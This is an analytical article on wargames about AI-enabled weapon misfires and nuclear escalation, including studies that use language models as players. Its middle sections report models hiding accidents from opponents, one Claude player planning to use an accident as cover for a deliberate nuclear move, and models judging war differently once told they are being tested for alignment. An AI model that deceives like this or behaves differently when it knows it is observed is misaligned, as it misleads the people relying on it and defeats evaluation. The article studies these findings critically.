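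The calming effect of drones may also lead to more incidents. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. Drones make a crisis safer only if the lower danger of each incident outweighs the increase in incidents. As an invented example, suppose a rival shoots down one crewed aircraft a year and half of such incidents lead to a military strike. If drones replaced the crewed aircraft and only one shootdown in ten led to a strike, five shootdowns a year would produce just as many strikes.

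Defence planners see an opportunity in uncrewed systems. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), written after the workshop exercise on rules for autonomous craft, describes them as a possible "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, because a leader who wants to do more than protest could destroy a drone instead of attacking a crew. CNAS warns that, for the same reason, both sides might set aside their safety rules for drones in a serious crisis. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the experts who took part in the exercise concluded that the United States and its allies should still adopt such rules, even if China does not.

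Attacks on uncrewed systems can also make escalation easier. In the RAND game, China may have considered its attacks on an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft fairly safe because nobody died, but the allies responded by sinking a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg likewise expects restraint to weaken if a state loses so many drones that its forces can no longer do their job. A 30-minute game about a single shootdown cannot show when that point comes. To find it, a designer would have to let losses accumulate over several moves and record when a team first chooses a crewed target.

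## Using language models as players

Human experts are scarce, and even Hoover's 48 teams were too few to detect moderate effects. With language-model players (large language models asked to play a role, a team or a state), researchers can run hundreds of games in hours, then change one line of the briefing and run them all again. If models made the same choices as experts, small samples would no longer be a problem.

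The US military tried to replace human wargame players with computer models before language models existed. According to research cited by Lamparth and colleagues, these early attempts led to more "rational" play but also to more use of nuclear weapons.

### Replaying the Taiwan game

Lamparth and colleagues tested language models as substitutes for human players by giving the Hoover script to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In each game, a single model wrote the whole discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then chose the team's orders. The researchers based the imaginary players' ages, careers and other traits on those of the first 107 human players. For each configuration they tried, ten teams played each of the eight versions of the scenario, for a total of 80 games.

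GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that there was no statistically significant difference in how often people and the model chose the action. With 80 model games and 48 human teams, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could count as a match for an action that half the teams chose. GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, matched people least often, so the results don't suggest that better models would be better substitutes for human players.

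The three treatments had similar effects on models and people. China's posture changed the choices of all three models, but the weapon's stated accuracy had no detectable effect on any of them. Crew training affected only GPT-3.5.

The models differed on how much to delegate to an AI-enabled weapon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the human-in-the-loop setting more often than people did, while GPT-3.5 chose auto-fire more often than the other two models. A designer using them to estimate how often leaders would delegate would therefore have obtained a different estimate from each model, and could not have told which was closest without the human games.

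The simulated discussions were also poor. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". It persisted even when the instructions stressed that players had to debate before agreeing. The researchers then described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath, and found no statistically significant difference in what the teams did. This is a serious failing because designers use teams partly to learn how people with different views, such as a cautious admiral and a hawkish diplomat, reach a joint decision. The researchers suggest that training a separate model for each player might work better.

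The length of the discussion affected the models' choices more than the players' personalities did. When the models wrote more dialogue before deciding, they chose more actions and more aggressive ones. The researchers settled on about 1,050 words per move after comparing the models' results at several lengths with the human results. That length brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' aggressiveness, but moved all three models further from the number of actions people chose. Some of the agreement with people may therefore come from this adjustment. A fairer test would use half the human games to choose the settings and the other half to measure agreement.

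The researchers also ran the replay with and without the president's three priorities, which begin with protecting American lives. When the priorities were included, GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and to use auto-fire, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to order the ships to hold fire. The priorities may push human players towards force too, which is worth testing.

### Crises between models

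In the Hoover replay, China followed a script, but other researchers have let models play all the states in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five early models run invented nations while another model described the consequences of their actions. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed some initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally jumped suddenly to violence or nuclear use.

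*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and added accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. The action did not have to match the announcement. The simulation then revealed both actions at once.

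Accidents could happen whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, starting with an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the player had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. An accident moved the action one to three steps up the list, so a state that meant only to make that announcement might instead deploy tactical nuclear weapons, test one or threaten the enemy's forces with them. The affected player learned that the escalation was unintended and could explain it in a later public statement, but the opponent saw only the action.

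Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling the opponent that an accident was unintended, but none ever did. Some planned to exploit the confusion. One Claude player wrote that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because the opponent would see both as part of one strategy.

Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament also began with accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. Both were cases of accidental escalation, although the model had already taken the crisis to an extreme.

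### Silence and suspicion

The game's rules make the models' silence less surprising. The player that escalated further usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A player that admitted an accident could not release sensor records or offer a joint investigation. It could only deny intent without evidence, which a guilty state could also do. Payne accepts that the models may have judged ambiguity to be in their interest. A better test of honesty would give players evidence they could share and some benefit from calming the crisis.

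Payne also argues that the models misread each other's accidents. They attributed an opponent's unexpected escalation to its character or intentions and did not consider a malfunction. Payne calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error.

Payne supports this with two quotations instead of a count, and one of them is weak evidence. After an accident by Claude, a Gemini player wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns, and took this as proof that Claude was willing to break international norms. Even at the highest accident rate, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is about 1 in 450, so Gemini was right to conclude that most of those moves were deliberate, even if the latest was not.

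Across the tournament as a whole, players also had reason to suspect that surprising moves were deliberate. Payne's figures imply that about 105 of some 650 actions went well beyond what the player had announced. Even if all 46 accidents were among them, more than half of these surprises were deliberate, so a careful player should have thought an accident possible but less likely than not. A researcher could measure attribution error by asking each player for the probability that the opponent's last move was an accident and comparing the answers with the true rate. Asking the same question about the player's own side, in a matching case, would show whether the model excuses itself more readily.

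The accidents also only roughly resemble a weapon misfiring. A misfire leaves wreckage, witnesses and perhaps a disabled ship, but Payne's players received only the name of a more aggressive action.

### Games that came out differently

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and no player chose any of the eight options for making concessions. League and Dawson expected similar results when they had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. In their first case, the players set their own goals and avoided war, but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

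League and Dawson's results suggest that the goal mattered more than the weapons, but they ran each case only a few times. Their players also wrote moves in their own words, while Payne's picked from a list. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference explains why their results differ from Payne's. They propose running a few hundred games with one fixed model, varying separately whether players have a set goal and whether they choose moves from a list.

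Payne's own results support the idea that instructions matter. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadline games used different scenarios, and some directly encouraged nuclear use. In one, players read that an enemy attack was imminent and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that used nuclear weapons in that scenario may simply have been following instructions.

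Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, and each of their eight models chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers about escalation. But they counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games. A player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision would use one in about a third of games lasting 20 decisions. GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's threshold in 64% of its games, so the counting method explains part of the gap between the results, but probably not all of it.

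In the George Mason University game of December 2023, GPT-4 played one committee and people played the other. According to Jaffer and Jones, the human committee threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and set red lines for China. GPT-4 was more cautious, mostly reacting to events and favouring high-level talks.

Jaffer and Jones suggest this caution helps explain why China attacked two Taiwanese islands when it faced the model but backed down against the humans. That is plausible, since weak signals can invite an attack, but one game of each kind is too few to confirm it. The Americans playing China also had some contact with the human committee's discussions, which could have affected how they treated that committee. The game still shows a flaw in judging a model by how aggressive its choices look, because restrained advice can lead to a war if the opponent takes advantage of it.

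| Game | Goal or pressure on the model | How it chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Backing down was costly; deadlines in 12 of 21 games | From a list of 30 actions | Tactical nuclear threshold crossed in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, first two cases | Players set their own goals | In its own words | No war |
| League and Dawson, third case | Red had to settle the dispute on its terms | In its own words | Nuclear use |
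| George Mason, 2023 | Advise the US president against human players | Recommendations each turn | More cautious than the human committee |

### What one sentence can change

Models in use in the second half of 2026 are also sensitive to small changes in their instructions. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenario varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost, each of which could be high or low. Every model judged each of the 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the test with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

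The sentence lowered the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, with decreases in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models before the sentence was added. Afterward, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. They did not consistently give more weight to civilian deaths.

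Chupilkin tested only this very direct sentence, so the effect of subtler hints is unknown. But a designer who mentions AI safety in the instructions could mistake its effect for the model's usual judgement. The language of the prompt can matter too. Jensen and colleagues report in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

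### Whether these games measure leaders

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that treating games between models as wargames is a category error, because such games provide data about models instead of people. They also suggest why models might escalate more than leaders would. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts therefore learns much more about the threats than about the doubts.

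Running more games cannot correct such a bias. League and Dawson compare it to a butcher's thumb on a scale, which makes the reading wrong no matter how many times the butcher weighs the steak. They also found that models sometimes reproduce historical events instead of responding to the game. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened in the game.

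League and Dawson nonetheless defend games between models, because AI will probably help leaders make decisions. If governments consult models after a misfire, the models' advice could affect whether the crisis escalates. League and Dawson therefore want to define wargaming as the study of decision-makers, whether human or not.

Both sides can be right, because they are asking different questions. Payne's games provide some evidence of what a model might recommend, but not of whether a president would follow the recommendation. To test that, a designer could give every human team the same misfire and let a random half consult a model. After the George Mason game, the human players said they would probably have considered, and often adopted, some of the model's ideas that they had not thought of, such as plans for evacuating civilians and countering Chinese propaganda.

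The designer would have to save the advice each team received, because it can vary widely. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others for 24% of the escalation questions. Two teams using the same model and the same briefing might therefore get different advice, one to calm the crisis and the other to threaten nuclear use. If the aim is to study how people respond to advice, it would be simpler to write the advice beforehand and give every team the same text.

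### Uses that are defensible now

Models are most useful before the experts arrive. Panda and Reddie recommend using them to draft scenario material, look for inconsistencies and prepare answers to questions players may ask. Checking one version of the Hoover script with a model might have revealed, for example, that it has the Chinese militia both staying near the carrier group and leaving it. Prepared answers would also help ensure that every team gets the same information.

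A designer can also have a model play the draft many times to find possible problems, such as orders that overlap or a line that changes the result unexpectedly, and then check them with people. Human players might disagree about an order that the model always chooses, so the designer should not drop a treatment just because it had no effect on the model.

A language model can suggest how an adversary might respond or play the adversary itself. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a George Mason exercise in November 2025 in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor.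 Some officers then wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument.

Specialists on Russia found the model's play coherent but too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted disproportionately, as they thought Moscow sometimes would. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which included a penalty for escalation. The model also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export there. An adversary this measured could make a misfire look less dangerous in a game than it should, because a disproportionate reaction is one of the main dangers. A model like this is suitable for rehearsals, but in the recorded sessions people should play the adversary or at least review the model's moves.

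After the game, a model can sort hundreds of pages of notes and mark where a team's stated reasons conflict with its decision. Human readers should check a sample without seeing the model's labels, since a systematic error by the model could be mistaken for a finding.

Designers should not use model teams to make up for a shortage of human teams. Suppose that 30% of 48 human teams choose auto-fire, and a designer adds 150 model teams, of which 60% choose it. The combined figure is about 53%. Its margin of error is about half as wide as for the human teams alone, but it is far from the human teams' 30%, which is what the designer set out to measure.

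## Judging how much a game proves

Reports on wargames often mix claims that a game can support with claims that it can't. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, studied a possible nuclear war over Taiwan using one exercise, Azure Dragon, and AI simulations based on its findings. The 15 players were academics, military officers, congressional staff and think tank experts. Heritage mainly concluded that limited nuclear war "could emerge" from heavy conventional fighting, which one game can support. It also concluded that nuclear use could stay limited, but only within a narrow and fragile band of conditions. One exercise with 15 people can't show how narrow that band is, because it can't measure how often crises leave it.

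### Four kinds of claim

A reader can grade a claim by asking what evidence it would need.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | A misfire can lead a team to order a strike | One game in which the players were free to do something else |
| Players reasoned this way | Teams held fire because they feared a wider war | Records of discussions, private answers and debriefs |
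| This factor changed decisions | Teams struck back less often when a machine had fired | Random assignment, a comparison group and enough teams |
| This is how likely it is in reality | One misfire in three will lead to war | Data from outside the game about crises, weapons and leaders |

One game is enough to show that something can happen, but only if the players made it happen. The militia deaths in the Hoover game were scripted, so they are not evidence that such a weapon can misfire. Luck can also decide a game. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) describes a board game at the US Naval War College in which a small Red force battered a larger Blue fleet after five lucky dice rolls in a row, which had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of happening. When a report depends on one surprising outcome, readers should check how the organisers arrived at it.

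Claims about players' reasoning depend on what the organisers recorded. Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that these games yield little good data about the conversations at the table. The researchers rely on written response plans, which record a group's consensus, and on surveys that ask individuals why they acted. People may later give neater reasons than the ones they acted on, so a report should state whether a quoted reason comes from the discussion or from a later survey.

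Authors who write that a weapon "drove" escalation, or that teams struck "because of" it, are claiming that the weapon changed the teams' decisions, so readers should look for a comparison group.

### Why games do not supply likelihood

Even a game with hundreds of teams would measure behaviour in only one kind of crisis. The overall chance that a crisis leads to a strike depends on all the kinds that might occur:

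*P*(strike) = sum over all kinds of crisis of [*P*(crisis is of this kind) × *P*(strike in this kind of crisis)]

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of teams order a strike in a scenario that begins after the first shots. If one in ten real naval crises reaches that point, and leaders order strikes in 5% of the others, the overall strike rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. If only one in a hundred reaches that point, the rate is about 5.4%. Only the 40% comes from the game, and it measures the choices of players rather than leaders.

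Organisers also choose scenarios close to disaster, because a calm crisis would waste the experts' time. Rubel notes that games about military operations often have an unrealistic or abbreviated political background so that the fighting can start. *Politically unthinkable*, an article on American debates about a possible Soviet first strike, argues that scenarios of nuclear use should include the political factors seen in real crises and wars involving nuclear states. In the games described in CSIS (2024), players acted as military commanders who could recommend nuclear use. The report set a good example by stating that the study did not address the likelihood of nuclear use and had minimised political factors.

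Schneider makes a more hopeful case for repeated games in the Hoover Institution's *Cyber-Rattling* (2023). Gaming "doesn't predict outcomes", Schneider says, but after many runs a researcher can see what usually happens and study the exceptions. People like Vladimir Putin, Schneider adds, do not fit the normal pattern. That is a serious problem for estimating the probability of war, because war may depend on one unusual leader.

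*Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) argues that designers should worry less about how likely events are and more about their consequences. Leaders who have lived through an unlikely disaster in a game may prepare for it instead of dismissing it. This is a good reason to play such games, but a vivid experience can also make an event seem more likely than it is.

Dark Winter, a two-day game held in June 2001 about a smallpox attack, shows how designers' assumptions can shape the lesson people draw from a game. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, a rate that Perla and McGrady consider far too high. Former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, later told Congress that the game had shown the country to be unprepared. The game could show how officials cope with an overwhelming epidemic, but not how severe a real one would be, because the designers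 had set the severity in advance. Other exercises then applied some of the same assumptions to different diseases.

### Threats to external validity

External validity is the degree to which a game's result holds for real leaders in a real crisis. Tecott warns that even if games are closer to real life than surveys are, they may still not be close enough. When the real decision could destroy cities and kill millions, it is "still a leap" to assume that players think as leaders would.

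| Threat | Sign in a report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Players are not leaders | The authors call players "experts" without listing their jobs | Describe their backgrounds and compare groups with different experience |
| Americans play Chinese roles | The text reads "China responded" without explaining who chose the response | State who played China, and use several teams with different views of Beijing |
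| Nobody risks anything | Many attacks, especially in the last move | Hide when the game will end, and compare groups instead of quoting one rate |
| Players guess the purpose | The invitation or title mentions AI accidents | Use a neutral title, and ask players afterwards what they thought the study was about |
| A facilitator steers | No written rules for deciding outcomes | Fix the rules in advance and log every intervention |
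| Time is compressed | The authors give the length of the crisis but not of the session | Give both, and vary the time limit |
| The sponsor wants a certain answer | The sponsor's staff act as umpires | Keep them out of that role and arrange an independent review |
| Organisers report selectively | Striking quotations but no counts | Choose the measures before the first session and publish every session's results |

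#### Who plays

Some evidence suggests that elite players behave differently from other people. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied records of games that American officials played during the Cold War. According to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, Pauly found these officials much more cautious about nuclear weapons than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. In SIGNAL, by contrast, Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences linked to expertise, but few of their players resembled a national security adviser.

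Elites also differ from one another. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which public opinion influenced British government officials' views on using nuclear weapons but had no statistically significant effect on the views of American officials or British parliamentarians. This is a reason not to treat "policymakers" as one group, though it doesn't prove that American officials ignore the public, since a small sample could also produce a null result.

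Using Americans to play Chinese leaders is riskier, because they may assume Beijing thinks as they do. Schneider calls this mirror-imaging, and warns that a series of games is probably biased if players always portray the adversary the same way. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards the US perspective. Perla and McGrady write that even expert teams playing an enemy cannot escape their own worldview. Running several teams playing China, each with a different briefing on what Beijing wants, would at least show how much the result depends on assumptions about its aims.

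#### Which way the bias runs

Rubel says players are more aggressive than real commanders because no lives are at stake, no subordinates protest when a player puts them in danger, and nobody has to live with the consequences after the game ends. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost groups of amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions.

If players tend to be too aggressive, a finding that teams held back is more convincing than a finding that they attacked. In DETEX, one of the Cold War games, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible. The players acting as American policymakers still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack. Their restraint is stronger evidence than it would be if the scenario had given them little reason to use the weapons.

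The direction of other biases is less clear. Players who guess that a game is about AI accidents may become more forgiving of a misfire, or more suspicious of the weapon. Some players also "fight the scenario", as Rubel puts it, by objecting to the story so that they have an excuse if they lose.

#### Time and steering

Players cannot do three days of thinking in the minute it takes organisers to move a game's clock forward by three days. Perla and McGrady consider this a basic limit of games in which people play roles. A short session leaves out fatigue, which might make leaders rash, but it also leaves out the chance to sleep on a decision or consult an ally.

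The Naval War College's Global 2000 game shows how organisers can shape a result by compressing time and steering decisions. The players had to act very quickly to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group from the control team played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made fast and aggressive decisions. These decisions let the military players attack first, and they won a crushing victory. The final report praised the speed of command that computer networks had made possible. Rubel, who watched the game, considers that judgement invalid because the political leadership was so unrealistic. Similar claims about AI warrant caution, because faster software will look decisive in any game where the president immediately approves everything.

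Rubel distinguishes games that follow fixed rules from games in which umpires decide the outcome. Umpires sometimes start with the situation they need for the next move and work backwards to the battle results that would produce it. Such a game can still expose a flaw in a plan, but it cannot show who would win.

#### What the scenario leaves out

Perla and McGrady use the term "sanitary fantasy" for a scenario in which nothing embarrassing happens. Their example is a game about the Iraq War without anything like the prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib, which damaged America's standing in the Arab world. A game about AI-enabled weapons could make the same mistake by leaving out a contractor who exaggerated the test results or a captain who switched to auto-fire without permission. Such omissions are hard to see in a written scenario, so readers have to ask what an investigator would find after a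 real accident.

#### Sponsors and reporting

*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a report by a group of experienced wargamers, lists three risk factors found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their experiments exactly. All three are present in wargaming, though the group stresses that this does not prove any particular game is dishonest.

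Their remedies include an independent review board and giving Blue a real chance of losing. Sponsors may play Red but should not play Blue or decide outcomes. The group also advises making a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, without letting those preconceptions drive the design. These aims are hard to reconcile, and organisers who want another contract will be tempted to favour consistency with the sponsor's preconceptions.

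Readers can test researchers' honesty by checking whether they report unwelcome results. Lamparth and colleagues report their null results, although they leave out the counts. They also disclose their funders, which include the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

Ignoring part of a game's results can do as much harm as reporting them selectively. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet tested their plan in a game. Historians often criticise the umpires for bringing back a Japanese carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game. Rubel defends them because the hit came from an unlikely dice roll. He thinks the real failure was that the planners seem to have ignored a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway. They did not order extra searches of the area from which an ambush might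 come, and American carriers attacked from there in the battle. An awkward question that appears only once in a report may therefore deserve more attention than the main findings.

### The debate over wargames as evidence

Rubel thinks games produce "indicative" knowledge. They can reveal possibilities and suggest what might cause what, but war has too many unknowns for a game to prove anything. Rubel recommends studying a game as one would study military history, by tracing each result to the decisions and rulings that produced it.

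Rubel also warns against counting how often something happens across different games. For example, several ships of one type might sink in two games. If the umpires were testing the ships' defences in the first game but sank the ships on purpose in the second to see how commanders would handle the reports, only the first game is evidence of whether the ships are vulnerable. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to findings that recurred across games, although the same senior experts kept attending and repeating their opinions. Games about AI and Taiwan could have the same problem if a small circle of Washington specialists plays most of them.

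Perla and McGrady argue that games are so persuasive because players, unlike readers, have to act in the story and then feel responsible for the result. They support this partly with psychological research on fiction, but admit that one of the experiments "doesn't prove much". Their argument is about how games change players, not whether the lessons are true. They accept that designers struggle to record why things happened in a game and cannot replicate it statistically, so they recommend combining games with analysis, exercises and history.

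Supporters of experimental wargames think designers can partly overcome this problem. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) proposes simple games about AI decision aids that researchers could run dozens or hundreds of times, with and without the aid. By contrast, Proud Prophet, an American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, was a single game played in 1983. It could show how leaders might lose control of nuclear escalation, but not that they usually would. According to Rautenbach, it helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control such escalation.

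Rubel's warning about counting does not apply to a series of identical games, because their designers intended the results to be comparable. The remaining disagreement is about realism, since a game simple enough to run 200 times may leave out what would matter most in a real crisis, such as an angry ally or a leak to the press.

Rubel also makes an exception for games about command and control, in which the battle is simulated but the players really do pass messages and misread reports. Researchers who repeat such a game can treat these results as experimental data. By the same reasoning, if a software aid proposes a bad target and a player approves it within ten seconds, a person really has deferred to a machine, even though the war that follows is imaginary. Games may therefore be more reliable evidence of whether people check a machine's advice than of whether governments would retaliate.

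#### What elite games reveal about restraint

Pauly's research uses old records to add evidence from games that involved senior officials, some of whom also managed real crises. The 26 games took place between 1958 and 1972. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that the crisis showed how realistic the economist Thomas Schelling's games had been.

Pauly searched the records for reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Players mentioned deterrence (the fear of retaliation) in 12 games. They mentioned practicality in nine, usually arguing that conventional weapons would be enough, and damage to their country's reputation in eight. They gave ethical reasons in three games and mentioned the fear of setting a precedent in one.

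Ludvik accepts that the records give little support to the theory that a moral taboo restrained American leaders, but finds about a quarter of the classifications of the players' remarks debatable. The scenarios also needed more description. One game is described only as "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is no surprise that nobody in the game used nuclear weapons.

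Counting the reasons players give can also miss reasons they act on but don't voice. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) examines the nuclear games that RAND ran in the 1950s. Mathematicians' games moved quickly to nuclear launches, while players in social scientists' games showed restraint. As the title suggests, people can make a moral choice without using moral words, and a search for those words would miss it.

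#### What surveys miss

The best argument for wargames is that they show how a group reaches a decision. For example, Panda and Reddie point to which intelligence players discount and whether team discussion makes them more or less aggressive. Researchers can use a survey to ask people for their reasons, but not to watch one adviser talk another out of a strike.

Games can also contradict what researchers expect. In the early 2010s, many experts feared that cyberattacks would start wars because they are quick and hard to trace. Schneider found that players rarely felt pressure to answer them with violence. Schneider suspects that working out what happened, and whether it was an accident, gives people emotional distance. A similar pause to investigate might calm a crisis after an AI-enabled weapon misfires, but the effect may not carry over, because sailors' deaths are much easier to grasp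 than a failing computer network.

### Checking a game against other methods

Other methods have different weaknesses, so they are useful for checking a game's results. Survey experiments can reach hundreds of people at low cost, but as SIGNAL showed, their results can differ noticeably from those of a game on the same question. Historical incidents involve real leaders and real deaths, but they are few and differ in too many ways to compare cleanly.

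Formal models use equations or computer simulations to work out what follows from a set of assumptions. Researchers could use one to estimate how many missiles two automated fleets could exchange before an order to stop reached them, but not to determine whether a president would give that order. Tecott suggests combining models with games. Modellers often have to guess how likely a commander is to make each choice, and could base those guesses on players' decisions. Umpires could use models to settle battles instead of making rough guesses under time pressure.

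Agreement between methods strengthens a claim if their errors are independent. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and each method is three times as likely to support a true claim as a false one. One supporting result raises the probability to 75%, a second to 90% and a third to 96%. But if two studies use the same players, script or assumptions, one mistake could affect both, so the second result raises the probability much less. Heritage's AI simulations drew on the findings of its exercise, so they are not an independent check on it.

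Lin-Greenberg's finding about drones has stronger support. In a game, a survey of officers and several real incidents, people responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The game's seven teams would be weak evidence on their own, and the incidents could have other explanations, but no single flaw easily accounts for all three results. The main reservation is that the same researcher designed the game and the survey. There is no comparable evidence on whether people retaliate less when a machine fired the fatal shot.

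### A checklist for one headline

A hypothetical study is reported under the headline "Wargame shows AI weapons will cause war with China". In the study, 12 teams of American officials and officers advise the president after a Chinese AI-enabled weapon sinks a US patrol boat by mistake. The sinking and China's messages are scripted. Seven teams order a strike on the ship that fired, and the game ends there. A group that campaigns for limits on such weapons sponsored the study.

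| Question | Answer in this study | Change to the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim about possibility, reasoning, cause or likelihood? | "Will" claims likelihood, which the game cannot supply | Remove "will" |
| What did the players choose? | The strike, but not the misfire | Make clear that the misfire was scripted |
| What was the comparison? | None | Remove "cause" |
| How far did the crisis go? | One strike, with no Chinese reply | Replace "war" with "strike" |
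| Who played each side? | Americans played the United States, and a script played China | Specify American teams |
| How many teams were there? | Seven of 12 ordered a strike | Give both numbers |
| Who paid, and who checked the results? | A campaign group paid, and nobody independent checked | Name the sponsor in the first paragraph |
| Does other evidence agree? | The study cites none | Describe it as one game |

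An accurate headline would be: "In one wargame, seven of 12 American teams order strike after scripted Chinese AI misfire".

To show that AI caused the strikes, the organisers would need to tell a second, randomly chosen group of teams that a Chinese officer had fired the same shot by mistake. If significantly more of those teams struck back, the organisers would have to conclude that attributing the shot to a machine made retaliation less likely.
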